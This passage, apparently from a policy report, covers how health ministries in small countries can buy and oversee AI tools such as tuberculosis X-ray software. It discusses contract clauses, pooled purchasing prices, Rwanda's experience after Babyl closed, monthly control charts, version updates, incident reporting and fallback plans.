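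WHO also has little capacity to spare after its staff losses in 2025, and people who can audit such models are scarce and expensive. Leaving ordinary AI devices to regional bodies, as Mateen and colleagues suggest, would free some staff, but those bodies are also short of money and reviewers. An audit of the model's file would have missed several of the problems at Penda, which had little to do with how OpenAI built its model. Replies were slow, officers ignored warnings, and early instructions led the tool to ask for tests the clinics did not offer.

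For now, WHO could do more with less money by keeping a hidden bank of local cases, as FIND does with X-rays. The Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a government agency, already holds about 5,000 questions and controls access to them. The researchers published another 524 that they used for scoring, so companies may train on those. If a few other countries contributed questions in their own languages, WHO could run each new model on the hidden questions and publish the results without seeing any company's secrets.

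## Writing the tender and the contract

Some health AI tools fall outside the device regulator's remit, as AI Consult does in Kenya. A ministry that buys one cannot count on the regulator to demand test results or order a withdrawal, but it can write those powers into the contract and make payment depend on the vendor's compliance. The same approach helps with X-ray software in countries whose device law covers only a few products.

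### How far a contract can replace the law

A contract binds only those who sign it. If a ministry uses its contract to suspend LungSort, the invented X-ray product, the ministry's ten vans will stop using the software, but a private hospital in the same town can keep using it. The ministry also has to be able to enforce the contract, which is hard for a small country dealing with a foreign company.

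Where courts are slow, or the company has no assets in the country, a right to compensation may be worth very little. International arbitration avoids the local courts but can easily cost more than the contract is worth. One current offer for tuberculosis software is $7,500 per X-ray machine for three years, so ten machines would bring the company only $75,000. Withholding payment is a better safeguard. The ministry can pay at the end of each quarter, or hold back a fifth of the fee until the software passes a yearly test. It can also require a bank guarantee that it can cash if the company defaults. Companies charge more to buyers with a reputation for paying late, so the ministry has to release the money promptly when the software passes.

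A sole bidder can refuse any clause it dislikes. Governments sometimes cause this problem themselves. According to the World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Public Sector Artificial Intelligence*, officials who feel unsure about AI tend to put off buying or stay with a few suppliers they know. A ministry can publish the draft contract with the tender, so that every bidder prices the same terms, and decide privately which clauses it would give up. It could concede on training or response times more safely than on testing, notice of changes, or the ministry's own copy of the data. Countries can also tender together, which makes the contract worth more to bidders.

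When a donor signs the contract, the ministry usually has no rights under it, even though its clinics use the software. The donor can fix this by making the ministry a party to the contract, or by requiring the vendor to sign a short agreement with the ministry on testing, data and exit. The contract should also say who will pay the vendor when the grant ends.

### Buying, hiring a builder and creating a market

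CGD sorts public purchases of AI into three cases, which call for different checks.

In the first, the government buys a finished product, such as tuberculosis software. The vendor can report how the product has performed, and the ministry can test every bidder's product locally and compare the results with the prices.

When a government hires a company to build something new, such as a tool that drafts referral letters in a national language, there is nothing to test yet, so the ministry has to judge the company. CGD thinks the usual screening of bidders works badly here, because a capable firm may never have built that particular thing. A ministry could pay three shortlisted firms a small fee to build a rough version in three weeks from the same 200 anonymised letters, and have its own doctors score the results. It should ask who will do the work and name them in the contract. Firms that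 mostly assemble other companies' components need the same checks.

The World Bank's latest development report includes a similar idea, according to KT Press (2026). A health agency could let a local company try out a diagnostic tool before the agency decides whether to buy it at scale.

In the third case, the product is technically possible but nobody sells it. For example, a government might want software that answers health questions in a language with two million speakers. It can offer a prize or a guaranteed purchase to any company whose product reaches a set score on a common test. The test determines which products qualify, so the government has to write it before anyone starts building. A small country's prize may attract no entrants, which is a good reason to offer it jointly with neighbours that share the language.

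CGD warns that a tender for a finished product will probably fail if too few vendors can supply one. It also raises the possibility of tying contracts to a benchmark, so that a government could switch supplier when a rival scores better, but questions whether benchmarks change too quickly for this. The idea looks workable for X-ray software, because the task stays the same for years and the ministry can keep its test images hidden. Tests for language-model tools go out of date sooner, so a contract should let the ministry replace the questions each year.

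### The clauses and what each one prevents

The examples below are for LungSort. The numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before award | Each bidder lends the ministry a working copy for eight weeks and lets it publish the results | Officials choose on the strength of a sales demonstration |
| Performance floor | The software flags at least 85 percent of the tuberculosis cases in the ministry's hidden set of local X-rays and clears at least 65 percent of the healthy people. The ministry may repeat the test every year | The software performs badly on local patients, and the company has broken no promise |
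| Version and changes | The contract covers version 5.1. The company gives 90 days' notice of any change and supports the old version for a year | The company replaces the model in every van overnight |
| Logs and audit | The ministry holds a record of every score, with the version and threshold, and may send an outside auditor | After a missed case, nobody can find out what the software showed |
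| Incident reports | The company reports any fault that could cause missed cases within three days, wherever it occurred | A fault discovered in another country goes on harming patients in this one |
| Data | The ministry owns the images and scores. The company may not train on them without separate written permission | The company builds its next product from patients' X-rays without asking, and may train on the hidden test images too |
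| Support and training | The company replaces a broken laptop within five working days and trains new staff every six months | A van stands idle, or an untrained officer guesses what a score means |
| Price after the pilot | The tender fixes the fee for five years after the pilot, with a limit on yearly increases | The company raises the price once staff depend on the software |
| Liability | The company pays to screen people again if a fault in its software sent them home | The ministry pays to trace thousands of people |
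| Exit | The company hands over all images and scores every quarter, in standard formats, and the vans may use the installed version for a year after the contract ends | The records and the service disappear together |

A performance floor has to allow for chance. Suppose the hidden set contains 100 people with tuberculosis and the floor is 85 percent. A product that would detect 90 percent of cases in the long run has about a 4 percent chance of failing, and one that would detect only 80 percent has about a 13 percent chance of passing. With 300 cases, the better product almost never fails and the weaker one passes about 2 percent of the time. If the ministry has only 100 cases, the contract should require a second test on fresh images before either side can end the contract, since a company that fails by one or two cases will have a fair complaint.

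The version clause can make it harder for the ministry to get improvements. CGD points out that governments should not have to wait for their next tender to benefit from better technology, but that even vendors cannot predict what future upgrades will look like. The contract can set conditions for accepting upgrades without defining them in advance. The vendor must offer each new version at no extra charge, and the ministry installs it only after it has performed at least as well as the old one on the hidden images.

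People go without screening while the government negotiates these terms. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) argues that governments closely examine the risks of adopting health technology but treat delay as safe. If LungSort's ten vans screen 80,000 people a year, 2 percent of whom have tuberculosis, software with 90 percent sensitivity would flag about 120 people with the disease each month. The institute's argument is a good reason to keep a contract template ready and start with two vans, but a weaker reason to leave clauses out, because most of them cost the company little if its product works.

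### Rwanda after Babylon's collapse

In March 2020, the Rwandan government signed a ten-year partnership with Babylon Health, a British company that operated there as Babyl. Patients registered by mobile phone and a clinician called them back, according to the Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020). *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), a study based on interviews and group discussions with 192 patients, health workers and Babyl agents, found that AI chatbots helped sort patients by urgency. Babyl reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities and enrolled at least two million people. More than 80 percent of its clients belonged to the public community health insurance scheme.

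Babylon was losing money everywhere. On 7 August 2023 its leaders emailed staff that they would begin winding down Babyl, the Rwandan service, while looking for a new owner, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*, which relays reporting by Forbes. Rwanda's health minister met the head of Babyl the same day to draw up a contingency plan. Two of Babylon's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy on 9 August. Two weeks after the email, Babyl's management was still saying that operations continued without interruption, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). The service stopped around 7 September, a former employee told allAfrica. The ministry said it was still in talks and advised people to go to their nearest health facility.

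Patients who did so probably arrived without a record of their earlier care, because health workers could not see Babyl's consultation records even while the service was running. The interview study describes Babyl as a donor-dependent system that ran in parallel with the clinics. It attributes the closure to several problems, such as missing agents and poor integration, but its interviews ended in January 2023, more than seven months before the service stopped. The collapse of the parent company explains the timing much more simply.

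Testing the quality of care would not have revealed the danger. ICTworks summarises a study in which Babyl's clinicians gathered more information and ordered 70 percent fewer unnecessary laboratory tests than clinicians who saw patients in person.

A contract could have required Babylon to copy records regularly into the clinics' own system and give early notice of financial trouble, and it could have given the government the right to take over the local staff and software, even though it couldn't have kept the company solvent. A ministry can also check a bidder's accounts and wait until it has a fallback before giving one company nearly every clinic. For LungSort, the laptop version is safer than the one on the company's server because it would keep working after a bankruptcy, provided the licence doesn't need renewing online.

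A local team developed Rwanda's next health apps, and the data stay in the country, according to The New Times' *Rwanda launches AI-powered mobile apps to improve health services*. This removes the risk of a foreign owner going bankrupt, but the ministry now has to pay and retain the people who maintain the software.

### Published guides and the staff they require

Several organisations publish free guidance on buying AI, most of it for buyers with more staff than a small health ministry has.

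The workbook in the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) advises that buyers with strong data science skills can set performance requirements more easily, which makes custom-built systems more realistic for them. A ministry without such skills can take this as a warning against commissioning one. The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) reports that one of the organisations that tried out the guide in Brazil was the Hospital das Clínicas, which wanted to connect more than 60 IT systems. A hospital of that size has technical staff that a district health office lacks. Fellows from Deloitte and Salesforce, which sell services and software to governments, helped write the guide.

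The British Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, developed alongside the Forum's guidelines, tells buyers to form a team from several disciplines, assess their data before the tender, describe the problem instead of a particular solution, and avoid lock-in. In a ministry with one IT officer, the team could include a radiographer, a laboratory manager and someone from the national university. The British agency that tests drivers and vehicles applied the Forum's guide by having one supplier build its model and another help to test it, according to U4SSC's *Procurement guidelines for smart sustainable cities*. A ministry could similarly pay a university to run the tests.

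The European Union's model clauses are contract text, so using them takes less technical knowledge and more legal skill. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, which public buyers can use voluntarily, come with a commentary and in two versions, a full one for high-risk AI and a light one for everything else. The full version suits software that decides who gets a tuberculosis test. Its clauses on documentation, risk management and human oversight are a useful starting draft for any country. But the clauses cover only duties under the EU's AI Act, not other law such as data protection, as datenrecht.ch points out. Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the commentary on the March 2025 update does little to explain how to fit the clauses into a complete contract. A ministry would need a lawyer to fit them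 in and to add terms on price and exit.

CGD notes that much of this guidance is more than five years old, predates the spread of language models, and suits rich countries with many vendors. For tuberculosis software, the Stop TB Partnership's practical guide is easier to use. It dates from 2021, so its prices are out of date, but it lists specifications and criteria for comparing bids, as well as items to budget for. Its intended readers include programme managers and radiographers.

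Following any of these guides takes staff time after the contract is signed. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) lists staff who can manage AI contracts among the things that prepare a government to benefit from AI. A ministry that can spare only one person should keep the contract short enough for that person to check every month.

### Pooled purchasing through the Global Drug Facility

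A ministry can avoid running its own tender by ordering through the Global Drug Facility, the Stop TB Partnership's purchasing service for tuberculosis products. The facility agrees terms with suppliers and lists their products and prices in a catalogue. Its licences for X-ray software allow unlimited readings, with or without an internet connection. Buyers must order the computer, installation and training along with the software.

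These are the October 2024 prices in US dollars, from the Stop TB Partnership (2024) catalogue. The last column adds the three-year licence, the computer and the training.

| Product | Perpetual licence | Three-year licence with support | Computer | Installation and training | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferRead DR Chest | 9,800 | 7,100 | 2,300 | 1,000 | 10,400 |
| CAD4TB | 8,975 | 8,552 | 2,750 | 1,064 | 12,366 |
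| qXR | 11,000 | 16,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 21,500 |

Pooled purchasing does not keep prices steady. When the facility first offered this software, a complete InferRead package cost $5,000 and a CAD4TB package $16,700, according to the Stop TB Partnership. By October 2024, a perpetual licence with the computer and training cost $13,100 for InferRead and $12,789 for CAD4TB.

The facility is looking for suppliers again, and i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026) invites software makers to apply by 31 December 2026. The facility will check their products against its quality and technical requirements, then invite the companies that pass to bid for long-term agreements and a place in the catalogue. A small ministry benefits from this screening for free, but the screening is little help in choosing the best product. InferRead, for example,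 has the lowest three-year total cost in the catalogue, but its specificity was below the usual minimum in the seven-country comparison.

Since July 2026, ministries have also been able to buy CAD4TB and Genki directly from their makers at the price that CHAI and Unitaid negotiated. The three-year fee of $7,500 covers installation, training, updates and maintenance. CHAI's announcement does not list a computer as included. With the facility's $2,750 computer, CAD4TB would cost $10,250 over three years, about $2,100 less than in the 2024 catalogue.

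By either route, the ministry still needs its own agreement with the supplier. The facility's long-term agreements are between the supplier and the facility or its purchasing agent, so a ministry should ask which rights under them it can use itself. A negotiated price also doesn't settle who owns the images or when the software may change.

### Licence price and total cost

Suppose a ministry equips one van for three years and is choosing between a $7,500 product and a free one. The van screens 8,000 people a year, 2 percent of whom have tuberculosis. Both products detect 90 percent of cases, but the paid one clears 70 percent of healthy people and the free one clears 50 percent. The seven-country comparison found even wider gaps between products.

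| Cost over three years (US dollars) | Paid product | Free product | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft Light portable X-ray kit, with training and extended warranty | 77,586 | 77,586 | Stop TB Partnership, 2024 |
| Computer | 2,750 | 2,750 | Stop TB Partnership, 2024 |
| Software | 7,500 | 0 | CHAI, 2026 |
| Staff | 45,000 | 45,000 | Assumed |
| Vehicle and fuel | 18,000 | 18,000 | Assumed |
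| Sputum tests at $10 each | 74,880 | 121,920 | Assumed |
| Total | 225,716 | 265,256 | |

The van with the free product costs nearly $40,000 more in total, because it sends about 4,700 more healthy people for a sputum test. Both vans find the same 432 people with tuberculosis. The licence is only about 3 percent of the total cost of the van with the paid product. Each percentage point of specificity saves about $2,350 in tests, so a free product costs more overall if its specificity is more than three points lower than the paid one's. If sputum tests cost $5, the gap would have to be more than six points.

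The ministry is more likely to find savings on the X-ray machine. The Peak, another portable kit in the 2024 catalogue, costs $26,705 with training and a three-year warranty extension, about $51,000 less than the Delft Light. But the ministry should include the Peak in its local test before choosing it.

The same figures show how much a liability clause needs to cover. Software companies commonly try to cap their liability at one year's fees, which for ten vans would be $25,000. If a faulty version ran in all ten vans for a month, about 6,700 people would need screening again. Rescreening them at roughly $9.40 each would cost about $63,000, not counting the cost of tracing them to their villages.

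## Overseeing the system after installation

A contract can give the ministry the right to test the software again and to stop using it, but somebody has to notice when to use those rights. In a small country, that may be one officer in the tuberculosis programme with a few hours a month to spare. Simple counts will reveal many faults but usually not the most harmful one, a rise in missed cases, so the officer also needs test images, reports from clinics and a plan for when something goes wrong.

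### What a small team can watch

The Stop TB Partnership guide proposes eight indicators for X-ray software and leaves each programme to decide how often to collect them and what values to expect. The indicators include the threshold but not the software version, staff disagreement with the software, or patient complaints. The list below adds these three and drops a few indicators that matter less.

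| Count each month | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of people the software flags | A new version or threshold, a failing X-ray machine, or different people coming to the vans |
| Share of images it rejects | A weak battery, a dirty detector or an untrained operator |
| Hours out of service | Lost signal, an expired licence or a broken laptop |
| Share of flagged people who give sputum | A shortage of tests, or staff who don't explain why the test matters |
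| Confirmed cases among people tested | More false alarms, rarer disease or a problem in the laboratory |
| Times staff overrode the score, in each direction | Staff distrust the software or have stopped questioning it |
| Complaints from staff and patients | Faults that none of the other counts cover |

The Ugandan screening project that Sung and colleagues describe gives an idea of what is normal. About 1 percent of eligible people had no recorded X-ray result, and 90 percent of those asked for sputum provided it.

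Overrides deserve more attention than they usually get. Under the conditions that the regulator set for LungSort, the invented X-ray product, a clinical officer may send anyone with symptoms for a sputum test, whatever the score. If no officer has done so in three months, they are probably following the score without using their own judgement. When an officer does override a low score, the laboratory result is one of the few chances to see whether the software was wrong to clear someone.

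Each month's record should give the version and threshold in use, copied from the screen rather than typed from memory. Even a study by Codlin and colleagues that compares two versions of one product gives the newer version's number as 3.9.0.1 in most places and 3.9.1.0 in another.

### When a monthly figure needs a look

Suppose three vans together take 2,000 X-rays a month and use CAD4TB at a threshold of 46. If 1 percent of the people X-rayed have tuberculosis and the software performs as it did in Thailand's test, it will flag 94.0 percent of those with the disease and 8.9 percent of the rest. That is about 195 people a month, or 9.75 percent of everyone X-rayed.

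Chance alone will move that figure up and down. The standard deviation measures the usual size of such movements:

Standard deviation = √[share flagged × (1 − share flagged) ÷ number of X-rays]

For these vans the standard deviation is √(0.0975 × 0.9025 ÷ 2,000), or 0.66 percentage points. If nothing has changed, almost every month will fall within three standard deviations of the average, between roughly 7.8 and 11.7 percent. The officer can draw lines at those two values and add a dot each month. This is called a control chart, and factories use it to spot machines that have gone out of adjustment. A dot would fall outside the lines by chance only about once in 30 years, so when one does, the officer should look for a cause.

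The chart is quite sensitive to a general shift in scores. If a fault in the X-ray machines lowered every score by four points, a threshold of 46 would work like a threshold of 50. Based on the Thai figures, the share flagged would then drop to 7.4 percent, just below the chart's lower line.

A chart for a single van is less sensitive. With 667 X-rays a month, the lines widen to about 6.3 and 13.2 percent, so one faulty machine can go unnoticed for longer. Charting each van separately still helps, because the officer can see one van drifting away from the other two. Six months in a row above the average are also worth checking, since chance produces such a run only about one time in 64.

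The ministry should take the average from the local test or, failing that, from the vans' first three months of work, rather than copy the Thai average. The Manila screening project flagged a third of people at a threshold where the Thai figures predicted a quarter.

### The cases nobody sees

Of the 195 people the software flags each month, about 176 are healthy, so the chart mostly tracks false alarms. If the software stopped detecting any tuberculosis but kept flagging healthy people at the same rate, the share flagged would fall only to 8.8 percent, well inside the chart's lines.

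Counting confirmed cases helps a little. The vans should find about 19 a month if everyone flagged gives a sputum sample, but the monthly count could range from about 6 to 32 by chance. A month with 12 cases would look ordinary, even though 12 is what the officer would expect if sensitivity had dropped to 60 percent.

Having a radiologist reread a few hundred of the X-rays that the software cleared is not a reliable way to detect a fall in sensitivity, because so few of them come from people with tuberculosis. With 1 percent prevalence and the Thai figures, about one in 1,500 of the people cleared has the disease. A radiologist who reread 300 of their X-rays and never made a mistake would have an 82 percent chance of finding no missed cases. If sensitivity fell to 70 percent, one in 300 of the people cleared would have the disease, and the same check would still find nothing 37 percent of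 the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding even one missed case at the normal rate, the ministry would have to examine about 4,500 people whom the software had cleared, which would cost $45,000 using sputum tests at $10 each.

A very large programme has the same problem. The Ugandan project screened more than 50,000 people and still had to guess how many cases it had missed.

To keep LungSort's approval, the company has to supply results from at least 200 tuberculosis patients with HIV, and it can't collect them by testing only patients the software flagged. As the Stop TB Partnership points out, if staff test only people above the threshold, measured sensitivity will always be 100 percent. So the company has to pay for sputum tests for everyone with HIV who visits the vans, whatever their score.

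Two cheaper methods give a partial view. The officer can ask for sputum from a few dozen people a month who scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are most concentrated. In Uganda, 0.8 percent of people tested who scored between 0.1 and 0.2 had tuberculosis, compared with 2.5 percent of those who scored between 0.4 and 0.59. These tests can show that the threshold is too high, but they can't show whether the software gives some ill people a score near zero. To look for those people, the officer can compare the list of people the vans cleared with the national register of people who started tuberculosis treatment in the following six months. The vans and the register have to use the same patient number, and missed patients who never reach a clinic will not appear in the register.

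### Updates move the threshold in either direction

An update can disrupt a programme even when the new version is better. Codlin and colleagues ran two versions of INSIGHT CXR on 2,708 stored X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of them from people with tuberculosis. With the threshold set at 0.217 for both, the older version flagged 253 of the 280 and cleared 46 percent of the others, while the newer version flagged 270 but cleared only 23 percent. A programme that installed the update without changing its threshold would have sent 570 more people for a sputum test to find 17 more cases.

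Raising the threshold to 0.480 fixed this. The newer version again flagged 253 of the 280 and cleared 43 percent of the others, about the same as before. It was better overall at telling ill people from healthy ones, mainly among older men who had previously had tuberculosis, but it was no better at the sensitivity a screening programme would normally choose.

CAD4TB moved the other way. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, used 12,890 X-rays from people with symptoms in Dhaka, Bangladesh. With each version set to catch 90 percent of cases, version 7 cleared 73 percent of people without tuberculosis and version 6 cleared 61 percent. But if a clinic had upgraded from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 60, sensitivity would have fallen from 92 to 88 percent. In the researchers' model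 of 20,000 patients, 19 percent of whom have tuberculosis, that means about 150 more missed cases. The threshold needed to catch 90 percent of cases fell from 62 in version 6 to 50 in version 7. For qXR, it moved only from 61 to 60 between versions.

An official therefore cannot predict which way an update will change the results. Laboratory staff will complain within days if referrals jump by a third, but nobody will complain if referrals fall, because everyone will have less work. The monthly chart would probably show either change, but only after the vans had screened a month's worth of people.

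Even the same version can score patients very differently in another country. In Dhaka, half the people with tuberculosis scored above 97 on CAD4TB version 7. In the South African national survey used for *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, the median score among people with tuberculosis was 70, and a quarter scored 27 or less. A threshold of 46 would have missed more than a quarter of them, compared with 6 percent in the Thai test. The survey team sought out people with the disease rather than waiting for them at a clinic. Of those it found, 57 percent had no symptoms and at least a quarter had HIV. The vans' rate of one missed case per 1,500 people cleared is therefore probably too optimistic for southern Africa.

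In 2022, Qin and colleagues called for an independent centre that would quickly evaluate each new version. In July 2024, some of the same researchers were still calling for a global strategy in the South African study, which tested products that had been on sale between 2020 and 2023. A ministry that waits for published evidence about its version will usually get it after the company has released a newer one.

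### Rerunning a reference set

The cheapest reliable check is to test the system on a reference set, such as the hidden local X-rays that the ministry uses to enforce the minimum performance in its contract. Whenever the company offers an update, the officer runs the old and new versions on the same images before the update is installed in any van.

If the set contains 300 people with tuberculosis, a drop in sensitivity from 94 to 84 percent means 30 more missed cases, a clear difference. Screening with the three vans would take 15 months to reach 300 people with the disease, and would not show which ones the software had missed. Running the software on the set takes perhaps a day and needs no patients or sputum tests. The ministry may also be the only body checking the update on patients like its own, since a predetermined change plan lets the company release it without another regulatory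 review.

The test set has to suit the question. Codlin and colleagues built theirs mostly from people whose X-rays a radiologist had already judged abnormal, so they warn against using it to choose a threshold for general screening. A ministry with a similar set can use it to compare versions, then run the new version on last month's ordinary images from the vans. Those images have no laboratory results, but they show how many people the new version would refer. If the laboratory can test 250 people a month and the new version would flag 400, the programme has to resolve the shortfall before installing the update.

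Equipment changes need the same care. After a change of laptop or server, the officer reruns the set and should get identical scores. The set can't test a new X-ray machine, because all the stored images came from the old one. Instead, the programme can X-ray about 50 volunteers, including some patients who have just started tuberculosis treatment, on both machines on the same day and compare each person's two scores. According to the Stop TB Partnership, a chest X-ray delivers well under a thirtieth of the radiation a person receives from the environment in a year, so an ethics committee may well approve the extra X-ray. If the new machine's scores are consistently five points lower, the programme has to lower the threshold for that van.

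Reference sets also become less reliable over time, because patients change and a company that processes the images on its own server could keep copies. Replacing a fifth of the set each year with recent cases deals with both problems, provided the officer compares results from the old and new sets using the same edition of the software.

### What counts as an incident, and who hears about it

A test that finds 94 of every 100 cases will miss six even when it works as intended, so one missed case does not prove that the software is faulty. Staff need a definition that separates ordinary errors from events worth investigating. A workable one is any event in which the software, its settings or the way staff used it harmed a patient or could have. This includes a score attached to the wrong person's file, a version or threshold that changed without notice, a high-confidence score for an image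 too blurred to read, and an outage that sent people home unscreened. Staff should still record single missed cases, because three from the same van in a month may have a common cause.

The clinical officer, radiographer or laboratory technician who notices the problem should need only one telephone number to call. The programme's officer writes down the details, saves the image and decides the same day whether the vans can keep working. The programme's officer then tells the regulator before telling the company, so that the regulator does not hear the company's explanation first. If the regulator has no powers over software, the ministry has to keep the file itself.

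Staff will report few missed diagnoses. *Governing AI for Pharmacovigilance in Low-Income Countries* (Dut, 2026) cites a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent in systems that monitor the safety of medicines. Missed diagnoses are harder to notice than drug reactions because the patient goes home reassured. Based on the Thai figures, the three vans would miss about 14 people a year. If staff reported 6 percent of these, the same share as for medicines, the officer would hear of fewer than one a year, so a year without reports is no evidence that the software is safe.

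Dut, who works partly for Australia's medicines regulator, writes that clinicians in Australia voluntarily supply 16 percent of reports, while companies, which are legally required to report, supply more. Dut also writes that most of the warnings South Sudan's regulator acted on came from outside its own laboratories. A software company is best placed to report faults because it can see them across all its customers, but it also has the most to lose from reporting them, so the contract should make reporting compulsory.

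Clinic staff may not report problems because they fear blame, find the form too long, or heard nothing back after an earlier report. An officer who rings each van crew once a month and asks what went wrong will probably learn more than from any form. A country with a national centre for reports about medicines can add a few lines to its form for details such as the software version, instead of setting up a separate system for AI.

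### How a foreign recall reaches the country

Suppose a European authority finds that LungSort 5.1 gives low scores to images from one make of detector. The company informs its contracted customers and the regulators in countries where it has registered the product. In a neighbouring country, a charity installed the software in two clinics as a free pilot. The regulator there has no file on the product and no local representative to call. The company sends its warning to the charity's head office, addressed to a project manager who left last year.

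The company may correct a software fault with an overnight update, leaving clinics unaware that anything was wrong. The update does not help patients whom the faulty version has already sent home.

A ministry can reduce this risk without any new law by keeping a list of every AI product in use in public clinics, however it arrived, with its version and a contact at the company. Once a month, the officer can search the recall notices published by the American and British regulators, by company name as well as product name, because products often have different names in different countries. This takes an hour or two for a dozen products. The ministry can also ask each company every year to update the list of incidents and recalls it provided before the purchase. Members of HealthAI's network may also get alerts through its early warning system.

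If a warning arrives, the programme can run the corrected version on the stored images and trace only the people whose result changes. Of the roughly 5,400 people the three vans clear in three months, that might be a few dozen. This costs much less than screening everyone again. It works only if the ministry holds the images and a log of the scores, and it will not help if the fault spoiled the images.

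### Agreeing the response beforehand

Officials find it hard to stop using a product that a minister has praised in public or a donor has paid for. The decision is easier if the ministry, the regulator and the company agreed before installation on what would trigger it. The triggers below are examples.

| Response | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | The reference set shows that the present one no longer gives the agreed sensitivity | The tuberculosis programme, in writing, for every van on the same day |
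| Restrict use | The software fails for one group of patients or one X-ray machine but works for the rest | The programme, which informs the regulator |
| Suspend | Sensitivity falls below the contract's floor, the version changes without notice, or a foreign regulator withdraws the product over missed diagnoses | One named officer in the programme or the regulator, the same day |
| Withdraw | The company has not corrected the fault within 90 days, or the corrected version fails the reference set | The regulator, after which the ministry ends the contract |

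A dot outside the lines on the monthly chart is a reason to rerun the reference set and check the machines, and the result determines the response. The table leaves out such dots because acting on one alone could shut down three vans over a busy market day.

Changing the threshold is the mildest response and the easiest to misuse. The Stop TB Partnership describes a quick method called reactive adjustment. A programme lowers the threshold by 0.05 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it finds a considerable number of cases below it, and raises the threshold if too few sputum tests are positive. This is reasonable for small corrections. But a programme sees wasted tests every day and rarely learns about missed cases, so its threshold will tend to rise. Rerunning the reference set before each increase would show how many more cases the higher threshold would miss.

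Suspending faulty software can do more harm than the fault. If the software's sensitivity fell from 94 to 80 percent, the three vans would find 16 people with tuberculosis a month instead of 19. If the officer switched it off without a replacement, the vans would find almost none. Suspension makes sense only if the fallback finds more cases than the faulty software, or if nobody can tell how bad the fault is.

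The best fallback is usually the previous version, which the vans can keep installed if the contract requires the company to support it. A radiologist in the capital could also read the images, but three vans would produce about 100 every working day, a heavy load for someone with other duties. The readers in Dhaka caught 88 percent of cases, so patients would lose little if a radiologist had the time.

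Every clinic can already fall back on asking about symptoms, but this is a poor way to screen. Almost half of the people with tuberculosis in the Vietnamese collection had none of the four symptoms that WHO tells screeners to ask about. In Uganda, 32 percent of everyone screened had coughed in the past month. At that rate, the three vans would send about 640 people a month for sputum tests instead of 195 and might still miss half the cases. If the laboratory can't handle that many, the programme should decide in advance whom to test first, such as people with HIV or a relative with tuberculosis. Each van should practise the fallback for a day every year, because the crews that have used the software longest may never have worked without it.
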